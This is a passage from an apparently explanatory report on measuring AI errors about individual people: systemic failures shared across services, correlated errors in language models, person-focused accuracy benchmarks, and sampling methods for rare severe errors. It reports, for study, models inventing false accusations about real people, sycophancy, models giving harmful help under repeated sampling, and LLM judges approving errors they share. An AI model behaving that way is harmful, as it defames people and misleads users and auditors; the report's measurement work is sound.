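| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| YELP (reviews) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
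| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

In all eleven datasets, systemic failure was more common than it would be if the systems' errors were independent. Its rate was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, so switching to a competitor when that system failed would have helped only about half the time.

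These figures count photographs, recordings and reviews. They would directly give shares of people only if each person appeared once, but one speaker can make many recordings.

A more basic objection is that some items are harder than others. Suppose two systems each get half of the hardest fifth of items wrong, independently of each other, and make no other mistakes. Each has an error rate of 10%, so if their errors were independent across all items, both would fail on 1% of them. Instead, both fail on 5%, even though they share no particular flaw.

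Toups and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounts for only part of the pattern. To reproduce their results, they had to assume that about a quarter of the items were around 3.5 times as hard as average. In a set of photographs that ten people had each labelled, the services failed together more often than expected even when all ten agreed about the emotion. The ratio of observed to expected failures was largest for the clearest photographs, while the difference between the two rates was largest for the most ambiguous ones, which is another reason to publish both.

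A systemic failure still does harm when it happens because a person's case is hard, just as a gap between groups still does harm when it can be explained. For example, people who have rarely been written about are probably hard cases for every language model.

Toups and colleagues found that as services improved, they were less likely to fix systemic failures than mistakes that at least one competitor had avoided. They examined every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes the service could have fixed, but on average only 10% of those it did fix.

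The clearest example is Amazon's service, whose error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of 303 reviews. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but it also started to fail on 78 others that both competitors were getting wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Amazon could truthfully have announced an improvement, even though customers with no working alternative would have been no better off as a group.

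Finally, Toups and colleagues compared two well-known models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result showing whether the lesion was malignant. Both pairs failed on the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. Both dermatologists were wrong on 155 images, or 24%. Independence is therefore a demanding standard, since a patient who seeks a second opinion from another doctor doesn't get an independent one either.

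For patients with the darkest skin, the two models were both wrong about the same patient 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. For patients with the lightest skin, this happened 1.5 points less often than if their errors were independent. The dermatologists' results showed no significant difference between skin tones in how often their errors coincided. Earlier work on the same images had found that both models and doctors were less accurate on darker skin, but it had not shown that the models' errors also coincided more often there. The comparison covered only two models and two doctors, so the result may not hold for others.

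### Shared errors in language models

The homogenization measure records only whether each system was wrong about a person, not whether the systems made the same error. If two chatbots invent the same fraud conviction for a dentist, the second answer looks like corroboration. A careful reader would notice the conflict if one of them invented a drink-driving charge instead.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

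Random picking is a weak baseline, since question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally far from the truth. But tempting answers can't easily explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

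Shared errors also affect audits that use models to check answers. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A judge that checked biographies from memory could approve a false accusation for the same reason. Monperrus avoided this problem by supplying the list of false claims.

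One study examined how shared errors could affect job applicants by having 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulating employers that interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, so using different models helped much less than one might expect.

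Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and people left out of interviews may still find work. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each employer could hire only one person. In this market, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked more, on average, when all employers used the same model. The most attractive candidates received several offers, took their favourite and left the other jobs open. An auditor who looked only at first-round rejections would miss this.

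The newest study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), suggests that the training that makes models more useful also makes different models reject the same people. It tested ten open models, both as base models, which have learned only to predict text, and as finished models, which have had further training. Each version chose between two fictional applicants for a job. The researchers created eight variants of one applicant, changing only the name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated every comparison 20 times. They counted the applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

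Systemic exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the finished ones. If each model had independently favoured either applicant with equal probability, the rate would have been about 1%. The increase is not necessarily bad, because the finished models gave more weight to skills and experience. They therefore agreed more often on which applicant was better qualified, and when every model chose the same applicant, every model rejected the other.

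But qualifications can't explain the differences between variants of the same applicant. The finished models excluded 20.1% of the older variants, whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 to 58, and 14.5% of the younger ones, aged 22 to 35. Across all eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Each finished model was biased against older applicants, by about 1 to 13 percentage points, so an older applicant could not count on another employer's model to offset the bias. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing each model separately is not enough.

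The applicants were short synthetic profiles, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models or to real hiring. Neither study shows how often different chatbots make the same false accusation about a private person. The same method could measure this if someone asked several chatbots about the same people and recorded the content of each false claim.

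### Consent, recruitment and ground truth

An auditor who follows individuals gets enough detail to calculate a tail average or a systemic failure rate, but needs far more cooperation than one who compares groups. Buolamwini and Gebru could take the photographs of 1,270 politicians from official websites, whereas an audit of what chatbots say about private people needs those people's help and creates a sensitive file on each of them.

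The Federal Trade Commission protected participants' privacy by splitting up the data. The credit agencies gave names and addresses to a mailing company, which received no credit information. They gave scores, ages and postcodes to the commission's staff, who never learned anyone's name. Only the researchers who conducted the interviews saw both sets of data, after the participant had given permission. A chatbot audit could use the same arrangement, with a consent form that also tells participants that typing their name into a commercial chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot.

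Privacy is a bigger obstacle to auditing systems that make decisions about people than to auditing chatbots. Bommasani and colleagues note that measuring systemic failure requires linking each person's results across organisations, which privacy rules may make difficult or impossible. An employer, for example, can't see whom other employers have rejected. But an auditor can ask every chatbot the same question about the same consenting person in an afternoon.

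Recruitment limits how rare an error the audit can detect. If chatbots make a ruinous false claim about one person in 10,000, instead of the 1% considered earlier, the audit needs a random sample of about 30,000 people rather than about 300. The credit study sent about 28 invitations for every participant it recruited, so recruiting 30,000 people at that rate would take more than 800,000 letters. An auditor could reduce the number by oversampling people at higher risk, such as those who share a name with a convicted criminal, and then giving them less weight when estimating the overall rate. The commission did something similar when it sent more invitations to people with low scores. Oversampling works only if the auditor can guess correctly who is at risk.

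The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse. Someone with a criminal conviction may not want a stranger to check it against a chatbot's account, while someone who has already found a false accusation against them online may be especially keen to join. The commission could test for this bias because it had anonymous credit data on the people who did not respond. Someone auditing a chatbot could at least compare how much has been published about those who agree and those who refuse.

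Finally, an audit needs a way to decide which claims are true. Monperrus calls his own knowledge "perfect ground truth", which is reasonable for the year of his doctorate. His word would be less convincing if a model had accused him of fraud, because a guilty person would deny it too. The credit study did not rely on participants' word alone, and this choice can change the measured error rate, since 26% disputed something but only 21% got a correction. No comparable dispute process covers chatbots, so an auditor would have to look for outside records. Court files can show whether a person has a conviction in a particular jurisdiction, but not whether a teacher was cruel to pupils or a manager harassed a colleague. An audit that drops every claim it can't verify would therefore leave out some of the most harmful accusations.

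## Benchmarks of factual accuracy about people

An auditor who follows individuals has to recruit them and find records to check the model's claims against. Benchmarks avoid both problems by asking about people whose lives are already documented, usually on Wikipedia. They are therefore practical to run on every new model, but they leave out most private citizens. A model's overall score depends on which people the benchmark includes and how it counts questions the model declines to answer.

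### Scoring a biography

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a widely used method for scoring long answers. It works as follows:

1. Choose people who have Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues chose 183, sampled evenly across five levels of fame and four world regions.
2. Ask the model "Tell me a bio of" each person, and set aside the answers in which it abstains.
3. Split each biography into atomic claims, which are short statements containing one piece of information each.
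4. Check each claim against English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
5. Calculate the share of claims in each biography that are supported.
6. Average those shares over all the biographies.

Splitting the text into separate claims is worthwhile because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. But it is slow, and human checking cost $4 per biography. In early 2023, InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and Perplexity AI, which searched the web, 71%. All three systems are long out of date.

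ChatGPT scored 58% because about 32% of its claims were unsupported and 10% were irrelevant, so the score does not mean that 42% were false. Some of the irrelevant claims would matter a great deal to the person asked about. When one system was asked about John Estes, it described William Estes, an actor, and the annotators marked those claims irrelevant. They would presumably have used the same label if the system had described a murderer with the same surname.

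The score also doesn't reflect how much a model writes. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT but made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, so its typical biography contained more errors.

### Short questions and their denominators

PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, uses short questions instead of biographies. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. The table's first two rows come from the card, and the others are calculated from them, assuming every answer was correct, wrong or an abstention.

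| PersonQA result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (OpenAI's "hallucination rate") | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstained | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are now outdated, but comparing them shows that a model can give more correct answers and more incorrect ones than its predecessor. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 12 more correctly than o1 and 17 more incorrectly. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and said that more research was needed to understand why.

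Of the two newer models, o4-mini made more false statements than o3. But o3 looks slightly worse in the last row because the denominator there is the number of questions left without a correct answer, and o3 left fewer.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how famous the people in PersonQA are. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details of the test. Norman and colleagues argue that benchmark questions, code and scores should be open, partly so that other researchers can repeat the tests. However, publishing questions about private people would also publish facts about them.

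Artificial Analysis uses the last row's denominator in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. None of the fields is devoted to people. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, the instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and a second model grades the answers. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

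net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Correct answers don't appear in the second formula, so a very accurate model can have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so its rate is about 12/21, or 57%. If it abstained on half the questions it now answers correctly, its rate would fall to about 12/60.5, or 20%, even though it would be less useful and make just as many false statements.

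Real results for two of Fable 5.2's predecessors show the same problem. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, however, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score didn't change.

A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. That net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, when the best score was 4.8. Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from a revised question set, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

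Despite these flaws, the hallucination rate may be the most relevant published figure for a little-known person. A model has so little information about such a person that it can answer almost no questions about them correctly, so what matters is whether it abstains or makes something up. If Fable 5.2 behaved as it does on the professional questions it fails, more than half of its responses about a private person would be wrong, far above its overall 12%. That assumption is very uncertain. A model may be better at detecting that it has no information about a person than that it has incomplete information about a legal rule, and companies may train models to be more careful about private individuals. A benchmark about people could test the assumption directly.

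### Invented names

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model does when it knows nothing about a subject by asking about things that don't exist. It also includes two tests based on Wikipedia, one with short questions and one that calls for longer answers. It generates new questions for each evaluation, so a developer can't train a model on the answers.

One set of invented items contains 8,000 nonexistent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, named by swapping parts of real names. The other contains businesses, events and products generated by language models, with web searches used to check that the names were unused. A model fails if it describes an item as though it existed. Averaged over the two sets, GPT-4o failed 42% of the time, Mistral-7B 86% and Llama-3.1-405B 7%. These are older models too, but the spread suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how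 a developer trains a model.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model can detect when it lacks information. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss real medicines as well as the invented ones. A chatbot that declined all questions about unfamiliar names would also do well on invented people.

None of the invented items is a person, and adapting the test to include people would be awkward. Almost any plausible name belongs to somebody, and a web search can't establish that no such person exists. An evaluator could add an invented employer and town to make the description unique, but if the model then invented a fraud conviction, a reader might still attribute it to a real person with the same name.

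HalluLens also defines hallucination more narrowly than most benchmarks, counting a statement only if it conflicts with the model's training data or with text the user supplied. A false accusation that a model learned from a malicious web page would be a factual error but not a hallucination. The distinction helps developers because the two problems need different remedies, but it makes no difference to the person accused. A safety report that included only hallucinations under this definition would miss the accusation.

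### The effect of obscurity

Min and colleagues measured a person's fame by how often Wikipedia mentions them or how often people view their page, whichever number was larger. This number was below 100 for the least-known group and at least 100,000 for the best-known. ChatGPT scored 80% on the best-known group and 16% on the least-known.

A benchmark's average score depends on which people it includes. ChatGPT would score about 74% if 90% of the people came from the best-known group and 10% from the least-known, and about 22% if those proportions were reversed. Weighting people by how often users ask about them would move the average towards the higher figure.

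Part of the drop may come from Wikipedia, since a short page leaves out many true facts. Min and colleagues looked elsewhere on the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about people in the two least-known groups and found that three were true. If one in ten of all unsupported claims were true, the score for the least-known group would rise from 16% to about 24%, still far below 80%. Thirty claims is a small sample, so the correction could be somewhat larger.

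Bang and colleagues found that models differ in whether they make more errors on obscure subjects. They sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty according to how central each page is in the network of links, and asked 500 short questions at each level. The pages cover all kinds of subjects, not only people. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often on obscure pages. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate among the questions it attempted stayed roughly constant because it abstained more as the subjects got more obscure. Over the whole test, Llama answered 32% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, while GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and about 43% wrongly.

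Bang and colleagues' test of longer answers can't show whether this holds for biographies, because it leaves out the five most difficult levels. They excluded these levels because models might abstain too often to produce enough text to evaluate. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it removes the people about whom models are most likely to invent a paragraph.

Obscurity also depends on the language. A mayor who is well known in Slovenia may hardly appear in English text, and a benchmark that checks claims against English Wikipedia would treat that mayor as obscure or leave them out. The Apertus 1.5 results mentioned earlier varied widely by language.

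Even the least-known people in *FActScore* have Wikipedia pages, but most people don't. Results for people without pages could be worse, or better if the model declines to answer when it lacks information. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found higher hallucination rates for subjects without a Wikipedia page. It contrasts this with LongFact, a benchmark of long answers on well-documented topics, where the GPT-5 models' hallucination rates were as low as about 1% even without web search.

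### Why facts seen once set a floor

The earlier theorem about birthdays helps explain why obscurity causes errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The theorem uses facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many facts the text is missing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one mention at random would have a 20% chance of removing a person's birthday from the text entirely. By the same reasoning, one more mention drawn from the same source would have about a 20% chance of concerning a person whose birthday the text had never included. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and statisticians still use it to gauge how much of a population a sample has missed.

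A base model learns to imitate its training text. It will therefore state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text would, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. In the theorem, N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only mention of a fact, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

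The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The third term is large for small datasets. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the floor is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

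The theorem does not imply that the model will get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised them. The number of these birthdays indicates how many other people the text left out, and the model has to guess about those people. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, adds that there is no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that appear more than once. It gives references to books and articles as an example. Models had become notorious for inventing such references, so the floor on errors is only one cause of hallucination.

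*Innovation* (2026) points out that a bound from the earlier work becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, and derives new bounds to complement it.

For little-known people, the theory predicts many wrong birthdays, birthplaces and job histories. It explains less about false accusations. "Does she have a criminal conviction?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/m is 2 and the theory no longer sets a floor on the error rate. The answers also follow a pattern, because most people have no conviction and a model that always answered no would usually be right. When a model invents a conviction, the cause is more likely something else, such as a leading question, a namesake, or an association like the one suspected in Lemley's case.

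### What search and abstention change

The floor on hallucination rates applies only to models that closely imitate their training text, and developers can avoid it. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. But most evaluations reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under that rule, guessing a person's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

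Web search helps most when the answer is short and easy to find. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the limit set by mistakes in the benchmark. Search can also supply a private person's job or home town, but only if a page lists it, and a search for a common name may return information about someone else.

In 2023, Perplexity AI's factual accuracy score was half as high for the least-known people as for the best-known, even though it could search the web and everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page. Its citations did not indicate which sentences were accurate, since they accompanied 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

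Search has improved since then but has not removed the problem. Fan and colleagues tested models on difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and told them to cite sources. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded), hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search and about 60% without. The judging system read the cited documents in full and found answers that cited real sources for details those sources did not contain. An accusation with such a citation would be particularly dangerous, because a reader who checked only that the source existed would be more likely to believe it. The benchmark contains no questions about private people, so the 30% rate can't serve as an estimate for them.

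### What the averages leave out

FActScore gives every claim in a biography the same weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version, lists this among the method's basic assumptions. In a ChatGPT biography of average length (35 claims), falsely saying that the person was convicted of a crime would lower the biography's score by about 3 percentage points and the whole benchmark's score by about 0.02 points, the same as a wrong birth year. The published formulas for PersonQA and AA-Omniscience have no severity scale either.

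Weighting all claims equally may have seemed harmless because a neutral request for a biography tends to produce neutral mistakes. Min and colleagues list errors in which Perplexity AI gave the wrong date for a fighter's American citizenship and said a baseball player was Pitcher of the Year rather than Pitcher of the Week. An evaluator who wanted to measure severe errors could keep the method and label each unsupported claim, for instance to mark those that allege a crime. This would add little work because the claims are already separate.

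The missing per-person results would be even easier to provide, because step 5 of the method already produces a score for each person before step 6 averages them. An evaluator could publish the distribution of these scores or calculate a tail average from them. The lowest-scoring 5% of the 183 people is about nine people, and someone could read their biographies in an afternoon. Generating new answers about those nine would show whether their low scores were due to chance. The published results should also include abstentions.

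Automated checkers can estimate a model's overall accuracy well but still misjudge individual claims. Min and colleagues built a checker that looks up each claim in Wikipedia. It estimated ChatGPT's overall score at 58.7%, almost the same as the 58.3% from human checkers, but its F1 score for identifying individual unsupported claims was only about 0.71. The overall estimate was close because the claims it wrongly approved and wrongly rejected roughly balanced out. If it approved a false accusation against someone, wrongly rejecting a different claim would not correct that error. A different checker, based on ChatGPT, had a better F1 score of 0.80 but put the overall score too high, at 65.1%, because it mostly erred by approving unsupported claims. Choosing between the two by the accuracy of their overall estimates would have selected the one that was worse at finding people harmed by false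 claims.

A checker can also be biased about particular people. Wikipedia describes Samuel Oboh as a Canadian architect, but several of the methods accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. One did so even with passages from Wikipedia to consult.

The remaining obstacle is that the sample is too small to catch rare errors. ChatGPT wrote roughly 157 of the 183 biographies and abstained on the rest. At the rate considered earlier, one ruinous false claim per 10,000 people, a test of that size would have less than a 2% chance of containing even one such claim.

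## Experiments that sample many answers to find rare, severe errors

Most benchmarks ask each question once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that almost always gets a harmless answer can occasionally get a ruinous one. OpenAI has more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *openai says has more than 1 billion active users*. If a billion people each asked one question a week, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen about 1,000 times a week. An evaluator who asked 10,000 questions once each would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

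Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 requests for harmful help, such as writing a phishing email, and had a grading model label the answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer when a model answered once and when it answered 10,000 times. The models picked the most likely word at every step for the single answer, and chose words with some randomness for the 10,000.

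| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. The requests ask for harmful help, not facts about real people, so these results don't measure defamation. But a one-answer test would miss a rare false accusation in the same way.

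The grader's mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers on average, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader wrongly flagged answers less often than this, at least on that model. In a search for false accusations, a person could read every flagged answer to remove the false alarms, but would not find the accusations that the grader missed.

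### What a clean test rules out

A test that finds no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent answers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an evaluator samples n answers and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about three million answers with no failures.

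Tests of AI systems can be too small to detect rare errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that finding no harmful answers to 520 prompts leaves an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the true rate of harmful answers. The largest prompt set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and finding no harmful answers there leaves a limit of 0.14%. If a model's true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73% of the time.

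The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more frequent than it is. Similarly, a test with 300 answers would give a limit of 1% even for a chatbot that never defamed anyone. This is useful in a safety report because a company with a clean result can lower its limit only by testing more.

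The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of all false accusations, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Repeated questions about the same person

The bound requires independent trials, and whether repeated answers count as independent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose an evaluator asks the same question about a dentist 3,000 times, each time in a new chat, and no answer contains an accusation. The bound then limits the chance of an accusation in the next answer to that question to about 0.1%, but the evaluator has learned very little about how the chatbot describes anyone else.

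Suppose the evaluator wants the rate across a population and asks about 300 people ten times each. If the chatbot either always accuses a given person or never does, nine of the ten answers add nothing. The limit is then 3/300, or 1%, and not 3/3,000. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an approximate formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers give as much information as about 545 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.55%.

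Correlations this high occur in practice. In *First, do NOHARM*, a medical benchmark, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on 11 versions of each of 100 patient cases and found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results for the same case. By the formula, their 1,100 items give only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collected 50 answers from one model to each question in six benchmarks. On all six, answers to the same question resembled each other more than answers to different questions did.

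To estimate an average error rate, an evaluator should ask about as many different people as possible. But one answer per person can't show whether the errors keep falling on the same people. Suppose one chatbot defames one person in 1,000 every time it is asked about them, and another defames each person in one of every 1,000 answers. A test that asks once about each of 3,000 people should find about three accusations in either case. Asking 100 more times about each of the accused people would distinguish the two chatbots, because the first would repeat the accusation every time and the second almost never would.

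*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning on patient records, similarly separates cases that a model gets right on every attempt from cases where it reaches the same wrong verdict every time. A false accusation that a chatbot makes consistently is worse for its victim than an occasional one, partly because a user who asks again will see it confirmed.

### Importance sampling

Generating millions of answers is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an established statistical method for estimating rare events. They take answers from a comparison model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the difference between the two models. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the comparison model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

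(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The grader sets h(x) to 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the comparison model would. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so evaluators can calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying each model's probabilities for the words in the answer.

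Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses a dentist in one answer out of 10,000, while the comparison model does so in half of its answers. In the simplest case, the comparison model is 5,000 times as likely as the chatbot to write each accusing answer, so each accusing answer gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the comparison model, about 250 contain an accusation, and the estimate of the chatbot's rate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the chatbot would contain no accusations about 95% of the time.

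The comparison model must be able to write every harmful answer the original could write, or the estimate will miss some of them. The estimate also gets noisier if the weights vary a lot, because a few answers then dominate the sum.

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 importance-sampled answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They also tried 20 leading questions designed to provoke hallucination and 20 designed to provoke sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Importance sampling helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

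These comparisons support the method for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. Below that, 10,000 ordinary answers usually contain no harmful ones, and the comparison on harmful requests excluded requests where ordinary sampling found none. One published estimate is five in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by ordinary sampling.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the riskiest of the 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate of the error rate for "Who is Jane Smith?" may therefore not hold even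 for a close paraphrase.

The estimates for individual questions can also help predict what will happen with new ones. If F(τ) is the share of tested questions whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The same formula could apply to people. If 1% of people each have more than a one-in-1,000 chance of a false accusation whenever someone asks about them, a new random sample of 100 people has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues found that predictions based on 30% of their paraphrases closely matched the results for the other 70%. Both sets came from the same pool of 309 requests, so this was easier than predicting results for unfamiliar topics.

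The method needs access to a model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots, although the companies that run them could. The researchers tested it only on small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Applying it to false accusations would also need a grader that could check the facts about each person.

### Tail averages and tail shapes

An evaluator who has scored many answers can summarise the worst of them with a tail average. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, did this for eleven models and 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. They collected one answer to each prompt and calculated each model's result as follows:

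1. Have three other language models judge every answer on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether its factual claims are sound), with scores from 0 for harmless to 1 for most harmful.
2. Combine the three judges' scores on each dimension with a formula that gives extra weight to the harshest judge.
3. Convert each combined score h to −ln(1 − h), and add the results for the four dimensions to get a risk score for the prompt.
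4. Average the risk scores of the worst 5% of prompts, which is about 45 prompts.

The logarithm makes scores near the maximum count heavily. A score of 0.5 on one dimension adds about 0.7 to the total, while a score of 0.99 adds about 4.6. The table shows four of the eleven models, most of them now outdated.

| Model | Mean risk score | Tail average | 95% interval for the tail average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
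| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher tail average. The intervals overlap, so this reversal could be due to chance. Ranking all eleven models by tail average instead of by mean swaps only these two.

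In the results published in *SHARP*, models whose means are within 10% of each other have tail averages that differ by at most about 13%. The abstract says that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the results don't show a gap that large in the tail average. For these models and prompts, the tail average adds little information beyond the mean. It could still matter elsewhere, since Systems A and B from the first section have identical means and very different tails.

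SHARP's tail score measures how badly a model handles its worst 45 prompts, but not whether any individual suffers repeated or severe errors. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the score can't distinguish a prompt the model always gets wrong from one it got wrong by chance. To identify the people most affected by errors, an evaluator would need repeated answers about each person.

Some researchers also estimate the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an outcome falls as its severity increases. If the tail is heavy, the next extreme answer could be much worse than the worst one seen so far. Two models could in theory have the same mean and tail average but different tail shapes.

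*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice. Before the main experiment, Zhou fixed the hypotheses, sample size and checks a result would have to pass. Four open models then each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the completions for toxicity.

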